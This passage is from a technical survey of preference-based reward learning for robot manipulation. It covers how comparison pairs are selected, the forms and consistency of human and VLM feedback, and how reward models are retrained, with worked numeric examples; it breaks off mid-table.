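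Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, mathematically analyze how to choose which trajectories to compare. A learner needs a policy that reaches the relevant states before it can obtain an informative trajectory. Searching directly for the two policies whose comparison would be most informative is computationally intractable. Their algorithm instead draws a random reward function from those that remain plausible given the answers so far, trains a policy on it, and asks a person to compare a trajectory from that policy with one from the previous policy.

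The policies differ here because each one does well under a reward that people might have, whereas Ding and colleagues' loss favors any difference between policies. The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that reinforcement learning can find a nearly optimal policy for any such reward. The SwingCup policies show how the second assumption can fail in manipulation.

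### Four rules for selecting pairs

Once the trajectories have been collected, the simplest way to choose pairs is uniform sampling, which gives every pair the same chance of being shown. Active selection instead scores candidate pairs by how much a person's answer would help train the reward model.

Ideally the score would be the expected value of information, meaning how much the robot's behavior is expected to improve after learning from the answer. Lee and colleagues explain that computing this is intractable because it requires predicting how the retrained policy would behave for each possible answer. The usual rules measure uncertainty about the answer instead.

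- Ensemble disagreement uses several reward models trained on the same comparisons. The score is the variance of their predictions.
- Entropy uses the predicted probability p that a person prefers the first clip. The score is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is one half.
- Expected information gain is the entropy of the models' average prediction minus the average of their separate entropies.

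Suppose three reward models predict how likely a person is to prefer the first clip in each of three pairs.

| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Variance | Entropy of the average | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.107 | 1.00 bit | 0.35 bits |
| Even | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 bit | 0 bits |
| Clear | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |

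All three models predict that people will split equally on the even pair, so an answer about it doesn't help determine which model is right. The entropy rule still gives this pair the highest possible score, the same as the disputed pair, because it uses only the average prediction.

An answer about the disputed pair changes how credible each model is. Suppose the three models start out equally credible, at one third each, and the person prefers the first clip. Weighting each model by the probability it gave to that answer changes their credibility to 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07. The uncertainty about which model is right falls from 1.58 bits to 1.23, a reduction of 0.35 bits, as shown in the table. The opposite answer would have reduced it by the same amount.

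Christiano and colleagues chose pairs using the disagreement among three models, each trained on a different random resample of the comparisons. They generated 10 times as many candidate pairs as they needed and showed people the tenth on which the models disagreed most. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) uses both disagreement and information gain to choose pairs from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. It gets the varied predictions these measures need from either an ensemble or dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network. The search can stop at any time and return the best pair found so far.

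All these rules score one pair at a time, so the 40 best pairs may all be nearly the same comparison. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues avoid this with optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics. They represent each pair by the difference between its two trajectories' features. A pair is valuable if this difference points in a direction that earlier comparisons cover poorly, and each pair added to the batch changes which directions those are.

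### Where active selection helped

Christiano and colleagues compared their disagreement rule with random pairs on the simulated robot tasks and the video games. The rule, which they call a crude approximation, made performance worse on some tasks. A plausible explanation is that three models give a noisy estimate of disagreement. The models may also disagree most about odd clips that have little to do with good behavior.

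Lee and colleagues tested uniform, disagreement and entropy sampling, with ten runs of each. The two active rules, disagreement and entropy, did better than uniform sampling on the four-legged walker but not on two simpler walking and running robots. In manipulation, the choice of rule made little difference for closing a drawer or opening a window. The active rules generally did better on the four harder tasks, which include opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole. A simple task may need so few distinctions that random pairs soon cover them.

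Both groups ran these tests with synthetic labelers, which can rank two clips correctly even when the difference is far too small for a person to see. The tests therefore do not capture the main practical drawback of active selection, that people may be unable to rank the pairs it chooses.

### Informative pairs that people can't tell apart

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, when every speed from 0 to 10 meters per second seems equally likely. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 meters per second would split the possibilities in half, so a correct answer would be very informative, but nobody can see the difference between those two speeds.

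Volume removal, then a popular rule for selecting pairs, tries to rule out as many candidate rewards as possible. Bıyık and colleagues proved that two identical clips achieve the rule's best possible score. The rule had worked in practice only because the search for the highest-scoring pair usually got stuck on a more useful one.

Information gain gives identical clips a score of zero, like the even pair in the table. It is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty the person would have, so it favors questions that the robot can't predict but the person can answer confidently. In a user study with 15 people in simulation and 12 on a physical robot arm, participants found these questions easier than those chosen by volume removal. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the resulting behavior.

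Bıyık and colleagues also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. They subtract a penalty, such as the time needed to answer, from each question's information gain, and stop when no remaining question's gain exceeds its penalty.

But information gain relies on a model of how people choose, and with neural networks that model can be badly wrong. For the disputed pair, Model 1 and Model 3 predict confident but opposite answers. If the clips differ only by a few millimeters of finger position, the person will say they can't tell. The formula doesn't account for this, because under the Bradley–Terry model a question's difficulty depends only on the gap between the scores, not on what the clips look like.

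Choosing pairs by disagreement can favor pairs that are hard to tell apart. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *CLARIFY*, using a synthetic labeler that skipped any pair whose true returns were too close. On four simulated tasks, the labeler could answer 13% to 32% of the pairs chosen by a disagreement-based method, compared with 36% to 50% for a baseline that didn't select by disagreement.

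Their own method uses the labeler's earlier responses to train a network that maps each segment to a point, placing segments far apart if the labeler could distinguish them and close together if not. It then favors pairs at distances where clear answers have outnumbered skips, and picks the most disputed pairs among those. The share of answerable pairs rose to between 47% and 76%.

Mu and colleagues also used human labelers on a walking task, with 100 labels in each of three runs. People could answer 63% of the pairs from the new method, and their answers matched the true reward 87% of the time. For pairs from disagreement selection, the figures were 53% and 67%. The samples are small, but they suggest that people skip hard pairs more often and make more mistakes on the ones they answer.

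Choosing only the easiest pairs doesn't work well either. When Mu and colleagues selected pairs only for clarity, success fell from 78% to 61% on a dial-turning task and from 68% to 49% on a sweeping task. They think the selected pairs were too similar.

### Selecting for visible motion

Ni and colleagues use a simpler test of whether a pair is easy to compare. They favor clips in which the gripper clearly moves, and pairs in which it moves in different directions.

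Their software first samples random pairs and estimates how tightly the gripper's positions cluster within each clip. A gripper that stays in one place produces a dense cluster and a low motion score. The software keeps the 30% of pairs with the most motion. For each remaining clip, it finds the main axis of movement, the line along which the positions vary most. It then selects the pairs whose axes have the lowest cosine similarity. An axis has no forward or backward direction, so unless the software assigns one consistently, this score can't reliably distinguish a move left from a move right.

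Ni and colleagues added their pair selection and exploration bonus to two earlier methods and ran each version five times on six simulated manipulation tasks, with 250 or 1,000 labels per task. The additions raised average success from 53% to 86% for the method of Lee and colleagues, and from 54% to 97% for a method called MRN. The best competing method reached 70%. Each addition helped on its own, and the combination learned most efficiently. Ni and colleagues also transferred policies trained in simulation to a physical arm, where their method opened a door in 85% of 20 trials, compared with at most 55% for the other methods.

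A synthetic labeler answered every question, so these results don't show that people found the pairs easier to compare. Since such a labeler has no trouble with similar clips, the selection rule must have helped for another reason, perhaps because clips with more motion contain more of the task. The rule would also suit some goals badly because it uses only the gripper's position. For example, it would pass over two HandOver clips that differ only in whether the fingers are crossed.

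### Predicting whether the labeler will answer

Wu and colleagues predict directly whether a pair will get an answer. Their VLM labeler often declines to choose between similar images, and every query takes about 30 seconds of computation whether or not it produces a label. They therefore train a small network on the VLM's past responses to estimate the chance that it will answer, and score each pair by

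predicted chance of an answer × expected information gain.

If the disputed pair, with a gain of 0.35 bits, has only a 20% chance of an answer, its score is 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.07. A pair with a gain of 0.15 bits and a 90% chance scores 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135, so the software would choose that pair instead. The network compares the overall content of the images and small spatial details, such as whether a gripper is slightly open. Wu and colleagues regularly recalibrate the network's estimates on recent queries, because the VLM may respond differently as the policy's behavior changes. A final step spreads each batch over different stages of the task to avoid near-duplicates.

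They tested the full system, including the exploration techniques described above, on six simulated tasks with five runs each, requesting 40 comparisons every 10,000 steps. The paper reports average success of 88.2% around the midpoint of training and 88.9% over the last tenth. The strongest competing VLM method, which chooses pairs at random, scored 65.3% and 65.1% at the same stages. The lead was therefore 22.9 points at the midpoint and 23.8 at the end, although the paper gives it as 23.3.

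In a separate comparison on a drawer-opening task, the new method saved queries almost entirely by avoiding ones the VLM would leave unanswered, and it learned only slightly more from each answer. Without the rough starting reward, it reached 30% success after 960 queries, 30% of which went unanswered. The competing method needed 1,640 queries, 56% of which went unanswered. The new method therefore used 676 answers and the other about 730, a difference of only 7%. Training time fell from 13.6 hours to 9.1.

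Wu and colleagues also tested the parts of the selection rule on the drawer task, using a synthetic labeler designed to decline and make mistakes as often as VLMs do.

| Selection rule | Success at midpoint | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 1% | 14% |
| Uncertainty only | 3% | 21% |
| Predicted chance of an answer only | 22% | 70% |
| Both combined | 58% | 81% |

Selecting for uncertainty alone was barely better than choosing at random, which fits the evidence that uncertain pairs are often unanswerable. Predicting answers helped most on its own. Adding uncertainty helped further, most clearly at the midpoint, though results varied a lot between runs. These results come from one task with one imitation labeler, so the relative sizes of the gains may not hold elsewhere.

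The full system also learned three tasks directly on a physical arm, using 500 to 720 comparisons per task. A person put the objects back between attempts, but a VLM did all the labeling.

In the simulated tests, each comparison was between two single images. A single image usually shows how far a drawer has opened, but it can't show whether the motion was smooth. Favoring answerable pairs also carries a risk in later rounds, because the remaining differences get smaller as policies improve. For example, wrinkles mattered only once the robot of Torne and colleagues could fold shorts reliably. A rule that avoids hard questions will tend to skip pairs with these small differences, even when a careful person could have judged them.

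## What people are asked and how consistent their answers are

The same pair of videos can produce different training data depending on the question people are asked. Ding and colleagues asked labelers which of two motions looked more human-like. If they had asked which attempt was better overall, speed and success would probably have influenced the answers too.

Researchers have asked people for several kinds of judgment, which differ in what the reward model's loss uses and in what happens when people see no difference.

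| Form | What the person provides | What the loss uses | What happens to ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A choice between two videos, or "not sure" | The difference between the two scores | Software drops them or splits them evenly |
| Absolute rating | A number for one video | The squared difference between score and rating | Equal ratings become equal targets |
| Reward curve | A line drawn over one video, from 0 to 1 | The order of moments within the video, and which of them count as success | Moments at similar heights have no effect on the order |
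| Comparison in words | A remark about one video, such as "move faster" | The difference between the video's score and that of an imagined improvement | The loss has no equivalent |
| Named qualities | A choice between two videos for each quality | The difference between the two scores on each quality | Software drops the tie for that quality only |

### When people can't choose

Christiano and colleagues let people choose either clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them. The researchers split an "equally good" answer evenly between the clips in the loss and discarded pairs that people couldn't compare.

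These two treatments have quite different effects on the HandOver attempts that the model scored at 2.0 and 1.2. If the step size is again 1 and the scores can move freely, an "equally good" answer lowers the first score by 0.19 and raises the second by the same amount, so the gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.42. If software discards the pair, the gap stays at 0.8.

Ding and colleagues let labelers answer "Left", "Right" or "Not Sure", and told them to choose a side only when they clearly saw a significant difference. Their loss covers only pairs with a winner, so it can't use "Not Sure" answers. When the same five people later evaluated policies with the same buttons, they chose "Not Sure" in 51% to 53% of trials on the training tasks and in 62% on new tasks. If they were unsure as often when labeling training pairs, each round's 1,000 comparisons contained about 500 usable answers, or roughly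 30 per task.

A "Not Sure" button also combines two situations. A labeler may see no difference between two grasps, which is evidence that their scores should be close. Or one grasp may look more natural and the other smoother, and the labeler can't decide which matters more. Dropping all "Not Sure" answers discards the evidence from the first situation, while treating them all as ties pushes the scores together without good reason in the second. Separate buttons, like those in the 2017 study, avoid this problem and add little work.

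In the video games, the synthetic labeler called two clips equal when neither contained any reward, which was fairly common. Christiano and colleagues found that these ties still gave the reward model significant information as long as there weren't too many of them.

### Ratings and reward curves

A rating requires watching only one video. The simplest loss is the squared difference between the model's score and the labeler's rating, so a score of 6 for an attempt rated 8 gives a loss of 4. Ratings also determine the zero point and scale, which comparisons do not, but only if people use the numbers consistently. If one labeler rates most attempts around 7 and another rates the same attempts around 5, the model has to fit conflicting numbers, even if both labelers rank the attempts identically.

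Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially for simulated robots. Inconsistent labelers are not the only problem with scores, because on the robot tasks, training the reward model on comparisons also worked much better than training it on each clip's true total reward, which contains no human error. This is likely because the size of the true reward varied substantially, which made exact values hard to predict. In the video games, the reward model effectively had to predict only the sign of each reward, and neither comparisons nor scores were consistently better.

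A reward curve rates every moment of an attempt. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, had people move a cursor through a video while drawing a line showing how close the robot was to finishing its task. One person could label hundreds of frames per minute. An attempt lasted at most 20 seconds, or 200 frames, so drawing its curve would take about a minute or less.

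Labelers largely agreed on which moments of an attempt were better, but they often used different overall scales. Cabi and colleagues therefore did not train the model to reproduce the heights of the curves. For two frames x and y from the same video, where the curve is more than 0.2 higher at y, they used

ranking loss = max(0, r(x) − r(y) + 0.1).

This loss is zero once the model scores y at least 0.1 above x. Suppose a labeler draws the curve at 0.4 when the gripper closes on a block and at 0.7 when it lifts the block, and the model scores these frames at 0.50 and 0.55. The loss is 0.05. A labeler who draws 0.2 and 0.5 produces the same loss, because shifting the whole curve doesn't change the difference between frames. But a labeler who draws 0.4 and 0.5 produces no ranking loss, because the difference is below the threshold. People who draw flat curves therefore have less influence on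 the model.

A second loss, with ten times the weight, trains the model to recognize success by scoring frames at 0.9 or more where the curve is above 0.85, and at 0.7 or less where it is below. This gives different videos a common reference point, which the ranking loss can't do because it only compares frames from the same attempt.

Curves show when an attempt went well or badly, which a single comparison of two whole attempts does not. They suit tasks with visible progress, such as lifting and stacking. Cabi and colleagues note that curves would be hard to draw for tasks where variable speed matters or the movement repeats, as in walking. Curves also seem poorly suited to judging posture, since a hand can make steady progress toward the goal with its fingers crossed.

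### Comments in words

A comparison provides at most one bit of information and doesn't include the person's reason. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (2025), Hirota, Yang and colleagues instead show people one attempt and ask how it should change. A person might answer "move farther from the stove".

The system first has to learn what such remarks mean. The researchers collect pairs of trajectories, each with a sentence describing how the second differs from the first. One network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, φ, and another turns each sentence into a list of the same length, ψ. Training makes ψ point from the first trajectory's φ towards the second's, so "move faster" becomes a direction in the space of trajectories. On held-out examples from two simulated settings, ψ pointed in roughly the right direction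 85% and 83% of the time.

When a person comments on a trajectory, software adds ψ to φ to represent an imagined improvement. The reward model then trains on the Bradley–Terry probability

P(improved version preferred to original) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(φ + ψ) − r(φ)))).

A second loss is based on the assumption that people mention the change that matters most to them. It trains the model to score the imagined improvement higher than versions based on remarks the person could have made but didn't. "Move farther from the stove" also counts, then, as evidence that the robot's distance from the stove matters more than its speed. In simulation, the two losses worked better together than either did alone.

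Both losses treat every remark as a request for change, so they can't use an answer such as "that was fine". A remark also gives the direction of the change but not the exact amount. The imagined trajectory may be farther from the stove than the person wants, or the robot may be unable to perform it.

Hirota and colleagues tested the method in studies of 10 people each, using a real arm that had to pick up a spoon while avoiding a pan. Compared with ordinary comparisons, remarks led to subjective scores that were 23.9% higher on average and improved time efficiency by 11.3%. The time saving is modest given that people watched one video per question instead of two, perhaps because thinking of a remark takes longer than clicking a button. Unlike comparisons, the method also required the researchers to first train the system to interpret remarks, which took 321 trajectories and 496 sentences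 from this kitchen scene.

### How much of an attempt to show

In the 2017 study, clips lasted one to two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to judge a pair. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. With very short clips, people needed a while to understand the situation. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length, and the researchers tried to use the shortest clips in that range.

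Single frames worked much worse than clips. On the simulated robot tasks, single frames would have required significantly more comparisons to match the results from clips. Even clips of one to two seconds may be too short in some settings. In the video game Q*bert, policies trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

Ding and colleagues showed people whole attempts, and each comparison took 10 to 20 seconds. The tasks lasted 20 to 600 time steps, or from under a second to about 25 seconds. They argue that a whole attempt usually makes the robot's intention clear and that shorter clips would be harder to judge usefully. For example, a clip from the middle of a throw might show a hand opening without showing whether it was releasing the object or dropping it. They did not test whole attempts against shorter clips.

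Torne and colleagues also use whole attempts, because two clips may come from different stages of a task. People would struggle to judge whether reaching for a plate in one clip is better than putting down a cup in another. This problem is smaller for walking, which looks much the same from one second to the next.

Comparing two whole attempts takes 15 seconds, in which a labeler working at the 2017 pace could judge three to five pairs of clips. The answer also doesn't show which moment decided it. On the table-setting task, Torne and colleagues trained a reward model on one overall preference per pair. In an example attempt, this model gave a large reward near the end, when the robot completed no major step. A model trained on separate qualities, such as how well the robot placed the cup, gave its rewards around the corresponding events. This is only one example, but it illustrates how hard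 it is to tell from a single answer which part of a long attempt was good.

### One overall preference or several named qualities

Suppose a robot has to move a piece of toast from a tray to a plate. In one attempt, it picks up the toast with its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic. In the other, it uses a spatula but drops the toast. Careful people asked which attempt is better overall could choose either one, and the same person might choose differently the next day.

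The freeform method of Torne and colleagues replaces this question with several narrower ones, each about a single quality. The first attempt is worse on hygiene and may be better on plating, and both judgments are easy to make. People chose the qualities themselves for the toast task, while the researchers provided a list for the other three real tasks.

The loss for a pair is the sum of the usual comparison losses, one for each quality k:

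loss = −Σₖ ln P(A preferred to B on quality k), where P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A, k) − r(B, k)))).

Here A is the attempt the person preferred on that quality. One network, built on a VLM, produces all the scores. It receives the name of the quality as text, so what it learns from answers about "speed" can also help it with "fast". If a person calls the attempts equivalent on one quality, software drops only that answer.

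People used 41 different labels when judging the 295 toast pairs. Many were synonyms, and the researchers sorted the labels into six topics. The final policy used five qualities: speed, smoothness, damage to the toast, hygiene and plating quality.

People produced labels about 1.85 times as fast when they answered several questions about each pair of videos instead of giving a single preference, because they could give several labels after watching one pair. But a pair with five labels would take about 2.7 times as long as a pair with one, so an hour of work would cover fewer different attempts. A pair's labels also give the model overlapping information, since they all describe the same two videos.

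To separate the effect of the questions from that of the number of labels, Torne and colleagues trained two versions of the method on one overall preference per pair. The first used the same number of pairs as the freeform method, and the second used many more so that the number of labels would be similar. They also trained policies without preferences, by imitating the original data and the robot's successful attempts. The table gives success rates on the four real tasks, with 20 trials per method on each.

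| Task | Imitation with successful attempts added | Overall preference, same number of pairs | Overall preference, similar number of labels | Named qualities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 65% | 64% | 77% | 94% |
| Putting toast on a plate | 30% | 0% | 10% | 70% |
| Folding shorts | 25% | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Putting a cube in a chosen bowl | 29% | 43% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | 37% | 33% | 34% | 75% |

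The paper's main reported gain is 38 percentage points, from an average of 37% for the next best method to 75% for its own. This figure comes from the four real tasks alone, although the abstract presents it as a result across those and two simulated tasks. The gain over asking for an overall preference, with a similar number of labels, is 41 points. Each average has a standard error of about 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain these gains.

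Two of the comparisons are not quite even. For folding shorts, the researchers collected only 1,336 overall preferences, while 239 pairs with 10 qualities each allow up to 2,390 labels. They considered a full match too expensive, although they still spent more time collecting the overall preferences than the freeform ones. The cube task favors named qualities by design, because the target bowl changes and an overall preference doesn't indicate which bowl the user wants. Named qualities still have a large advantage without the cube task, averaging 73% compared with 39% for an overall preference with a similar number of labels.

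The simulated results are more mixed. On the task of placing two objects in the right order, overall preferences reached 79% success when there were as many of them as freeform labels. The freeform method reached 84%, a difference within the margin of error, so named qualities may have had little effect beyond providing more labels.

The other simulated task was to place a nut on the right-hand peg quickly. The demonstrations included fast placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. The freeform policy learned to combine "fast" with "right peg" and took 253 time steps on average, while the policy trained on the same number of overall preferences took 392. Both policies almost always succeeded, so named qualities mainly helped the policy combine behaviors that never occurred together in the data.

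Separating the qualities only postpones the difficult choice about the toast. Someone still has to set a target score for each quality before running the policy, and if the robot can't be both hygienic and careful, that person has to decide which matters more. But they can change their mind without collecting new labels.

### Disagreement between labelers

People may disagree even about a single quality. Ding and colleagues calculated how strongly each of the five labelers preferred each set of policies in each of two tasks, one with a switch and one in which each hand throws a ball for the other to catch. Most of these scores matched the overall preference, but some did not.

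Each person judged a different random sample of pairs, so some of the apparent disagreement may come from the videos they happened to see. For example, a policy looks better when the sample pairs it with poor ones. Measuring disagreement properly would require several people to judge the same pairs. The results would also help to interpret a reward model's accuracy, since no model can match everyone's answers when people disagree about the same pair.

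Christiano and colleagues measured the combined effect of human errors and disagreements by comparing human labels with error-free synthetic ones. On the simulated robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient. In the video games, training on human labels often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer synthetic labels. Possible reasons for this gap include mistakes, inconsistency between contractors who labeled the same training run, and their uneven pace.

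Human labels that depart from the official reward can still be useful. On a four-legged robot, human labels worked better than synthetic ones, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. In the racing game Enduro, people tended to reward any progress toward passing another car, which helped the policy learn to pass. That policy did better than one trained by the same algorithm on the game's own score.

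### Simulating mistaken and inconsistent people

Researchers can test a method much faster with labels from a program than with labels from people, but a program that always answers correctly makes the problem too easy. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark from the team behind PEBBLE, therefore gives synthetic labelers human-like faults. Its labeling program has access to the true reward but can depart from perfect answers in five ways.

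- It skips a pair if the total reward of both clips is below a threshold, as a person might when neither clip shows the desired behavior.
- It calls the clips equal if their total rewards differ by less than a threshold.
- It chooses at random according to the Bradley–Terry rule, with the coefficient β controlling its consistency.
- It reverses its answer with a fixed probability, to imitate accidental clicks.
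- It gives less weight to earlier moments, to imitate people who mostly remember the end of a clip. With the benchmark's setting of 0.9, the reward 10 steps before the end counts for only 35% of its value.

Random choice and accidental clicks produce different patterns of errors. With β equal to 1, the labeler picks the worse clip 31% of the time when the true rewards differ by 0.8, but only 2% of the time when they differ by 4. Accidental reversals are equally common for obvious and close pairs. The benchmark reverses 10% of answers. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random, which produces half as many errors because half of the random answers are correct by chance.

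Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method on two walking tasks and two manipulation tasks, introducing one labeling fault at a time. Both methods did fairly well when the labels were correct, even if the labeler skipped pairs or declared ties. They often did poorly when the labeler chose at random or accidentally reversed a preference.

On the four-legged walker, a labeler that skipped pairs or declared ties was more useful than one that always picked the better clip, which supports letting people decline to choose. When two clips are nearly identical, a forced choice trains the reward model to separate their scores as strongly as a choice between clips that clearly differ in quality.

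Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, combined these faults in a simulated crowd. For each task, they created 100 labelers with different settings, including error rates between 0 and 20%, and picked one at random for each answer. On a two-legged walking task, PEBBLE scored about 500 with this crowd, compared with 1,000 with a perfect labeler. On a four-legged walking task, it failed to learn a workable policy with this crowd.

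Their remedy makes the reward model less sensitive to individual answers. The model first converts each state and action into a probability distribution over a list of hidden numbers, then calculates the reward from a sample of that distribution. Training minimizes

loss = comparison loss + 100 × distance of the distribution from a standard bell curve,

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much two distributions differ. The large penalty limits how much the hidden numbers can vary between inputs, so the model has less room to fit contradictory labels. Xue and colleagues also average several reward models, giving more weight to those whose distribution lies further from the bell curve. They interpret a large distance as a sign that the model is confident about the input.

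On a running task, raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 10 and then to 100 increased the score from around 200 to 400 and then to nearly 600. The full method almost restored the performance achieved with a perfect labeler on pressing a button and using a hammer, and recovered part of the loss on sweeping an object into a hole. It helped most with 100 labelers. With a single unreliable labeler, both PEBBLE and the new method did worse than with a perfect one.

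Despite the paper's title, all 100 simulated labelers had the same preferences. Their answers came from the same true reward and differed only in reliability. Smoothing out differences in reliability makes sense, but real people may also want different things. If three labelers like a quick handover and two like a gentle one, there is no single correct reward to recover, and smoothing would probably produce the majority's choice or a compromise. The simulated errors also don't depend on what the video shows. Five people watching from the same camera angle might all miss the same bent finger, and neither more labelers nor a stronger penalty would correct that.

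### Vision-language models as labelers

A VLM can answer comparisons without tiring, and researchers only have to describe the goal in words. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested this on seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, folding cloth and straightening a rope. The VLM received two images and a sentence about the goal. It first described and compared the images, then chose one or reported no discernible difference. Software dropped the pairs with no discernible difference. Asking for a choice without the description and comparison step gave lower success on three of the four tasks where they tried it.

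To check the labels, the researchers sorted the image pairs into 10 groups by their difference in true progress. The VLM gave more correct answers than incorrect ones on every task. It generally made errors and answered "no difference" less often as the images became more different, much as one would expect from people. This trend was clearest for balancing a pole, opening the drawer and pushing a ball into a goal.

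These labels were accurate enough to train good policies. On six of the seven tasks, the policies did as well as or better than those trained with a synthetic labeler that used the true reward. They did better on the sweeping task, possibly because the hand-written reward also encouraged the robot to grasp the object, which the task didn't require.

Like people, the VLM gave more useful answers when comparing images than when rating them. Wang and colleagues also had it score single images from 0 to 1, which worked less well than comparison on every task. For the drawer, the reward model's output stayed at zero, probably because the VLM had scored most images 0. Rewards can also be based on the similarity between an image and a description of the task, but of these tasks, that worked only for balancing the pole. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling*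 describes such similarity scores as noisy, inconsistent and heavily dependent on how the description is worded.

The accuracy results come from Gemini Pro and GPT-4V, and much stronger models have since replaced both. Gemini Pro did so poorly on folding cloth that Wang and colleagues used GPT-4V for that task. Current VLMs probably make fewer mistakes, though the one used in SPEAR (2026) still gave no answer for many pairs of similar images.

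This evidence has other limits that a stronger model would not remove. Wang and colleagues checked the labels against the simulator's reward, not against people's answers. The labels also provide no evidence about judging motion, because the VLM compared still images. For the drawer, ball and sweeping tasks, the researchers also made the robot invisible so that the VLM would focus on the object.

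Researchers who want a VLM to judge motion would need to show it videos that include the robot. They could then have the VLM and two people label the same few hundred pairs. If the VLM agrees with each person about as often as the two people agree with each other, it is a reasonable substitute for human labelers on that task. The researchers would have to repeat the check as the policies improve.

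## Retraining the reward model and fine-tuning the robot's policy

After each batch of comparisons, researchers retrain the reward model and then the policies. It is hard to teach the reward model enough from a few thousand answers, and then to change how the robot moves without ruining its ability to do the task.

### One retraining, step by step

The reward model of Ding and colleagues scores one hand at a time. It receives 24 joint positions and 20 motor commands for each of eight consecutive time steps, or 352 numbers. These pass through five hidden layers to produce a single score between −1 and 1. The full HandOver record for the same eight steps would contain 3,504 numbers. A smaller input needs a smaller network and fewer labels, and these 352 numbers mean the same thing in every task.

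Eight consecutive steps show speed and jerkiness as well as posture. Ding and colleagues leave the movement of the hand's base out of the input because they assume that whether a motion looks human depends mostly on how the fingers move relative to each other. A hand that swings wildly with relaxed fingers could therefore score well.

Retraining begins by pooling the new comparisons with all the earlier ones. By the fourth round, only a quarter of the 4,000 comparisons describe recent policies. The old ones are still useful because they show mistakes that the policies no longer make. If the latest videos show no crossed fingers, training only on those videos would not teach the reward model to keep scoring crossed fingers low, and the policies could drift back to them. However, each new batch has less influence than the one before.

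Ding and colleagues use a warm start, continuing training from the previous round's network. This saves time, but the network may retain biases it learned from early, unrepresentative videos. They did not compare the warm start with training from scratch, which would take little compute for a network this small.

Researchers should also hold out some comparisons to check the model. Ding and colleagues describe no such set. With a model like theirs, researchers have to split the data before software cuts the trajectories into windows, because neighboring windows share seven of their eight time steps. If one window is in the training set and the next is in the test set, the test is nearly worthless. With warm starts, a held-out comparison also has to stay held out in every round. Otherwise, a comparison used for training in round two could move to the test set in round three, after the network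 has already been trained on it.

The last step is to normalize the reward model's scores. Comparisons determine the spread of the scores only loosely, so a retrained model might rank behavior exactly as before but with scores twice as far apart, which would double its influence on the policy. Christiano and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the scores to a fixed spread. Ding and colleagues use a tanh function, which only keeps the scores between −1 and 1. A model whose scores for real behavior run from −0.1 to 0.1 would still have a tenth of the influence of one that uses the whole range.

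### Why 100,000 examples are still 1,000 answers

An attempt of H time steps contains H − 7 windows of eight steps, so an attempt of 150 steps contains 143. If a person prefers one attempt to another, software marks windows from the preferred attempt as better than windows from the other. Each answer provides 100 to 200 windows, which gives the 100,000 to 200,000 training examples in each round.

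Many of these examples are misleading. Suppose a hand crosses its fingers for half a second and otherwise moves normally. The person rejects the attempt, and its normal windows receive the same bad label as the ones with crossed fingers. Training can still work because normal windows also appear in attempts that people prefer, so over many comparisons the upward and downward corrections to the normal windows' scores roughly cancel. Crossed fingers appear mostly in rejected attempts, so their score falls.

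This cancellation depends on having many different comparisons. Cutting the same attempts into more windows doesn't help, because every window from an attempt gets the same label. One careless click produces 143 wrong labels, all with the same error. For the same reason, treating 100,000 windows as 100,000 separate judgments greatly overstates how certain the result is.

Using windows also gives long tasks more weight. The shortest tasks yield 13 windows per attempt and the longest yield 593, so an answer about the longest attempts counts about 46 times as much as one about the shortest, unless the software corrects for length. Ding and colleagues don't mention such a correction.

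Christiano and colleagues avoid both problems by adding up the scores of the steps in each clip and comparing the two totals. Each answer then contributes one term to the loss, and the network must learn which steps explain it. This makes learning harder, but it doesn't require assuming that every moment of a preferred clip is good.

### Several models and mistaken answers

Christiano and colleagues use the same three reward models to choose pairs and to supply the reward. From a pool of n comparisons, each model gets its own sample of n, drawn at random with replacement, so some comparisons appear more than once and others not at all. The chance that a particular comparison is never drawn is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is close to 1/e, or 37%. With 700 comparisons, each sample leaves out about 257. The researchers set aside the same share to validate each model.

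They control overfitting by penalizing large network weights. They adjust the penalty so that the loss on this validation set of held-out comparisons stays between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A higher ratio would suggest that the model is memorizing answers, and a lower one would suggest that the penalty is too strong for it to learn much detail.

The final score averages the three models' scores, each normalized first so that no model dominates just because its numbers are larger. The models make different mistakes on unfamiliar behavior, so averaging should make it harder for a policy to find a motion that all of them overrate. Christiano and colleagues also tested a single model, but they had to choose pairs at random because measuring disagreement requires several models. The test therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of averaging.

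The assumption that 10% of answers are random affects how much a surprising answer changes the reward model. Suppose the model scores A higher than B, but the person picks B. The table shows how much this answer changes each score in one step, if the step size is 1 and the scores can move freely.

| Score gap before the answer | Correction without the assumption | Correction with the assumption |
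|---|---|---|
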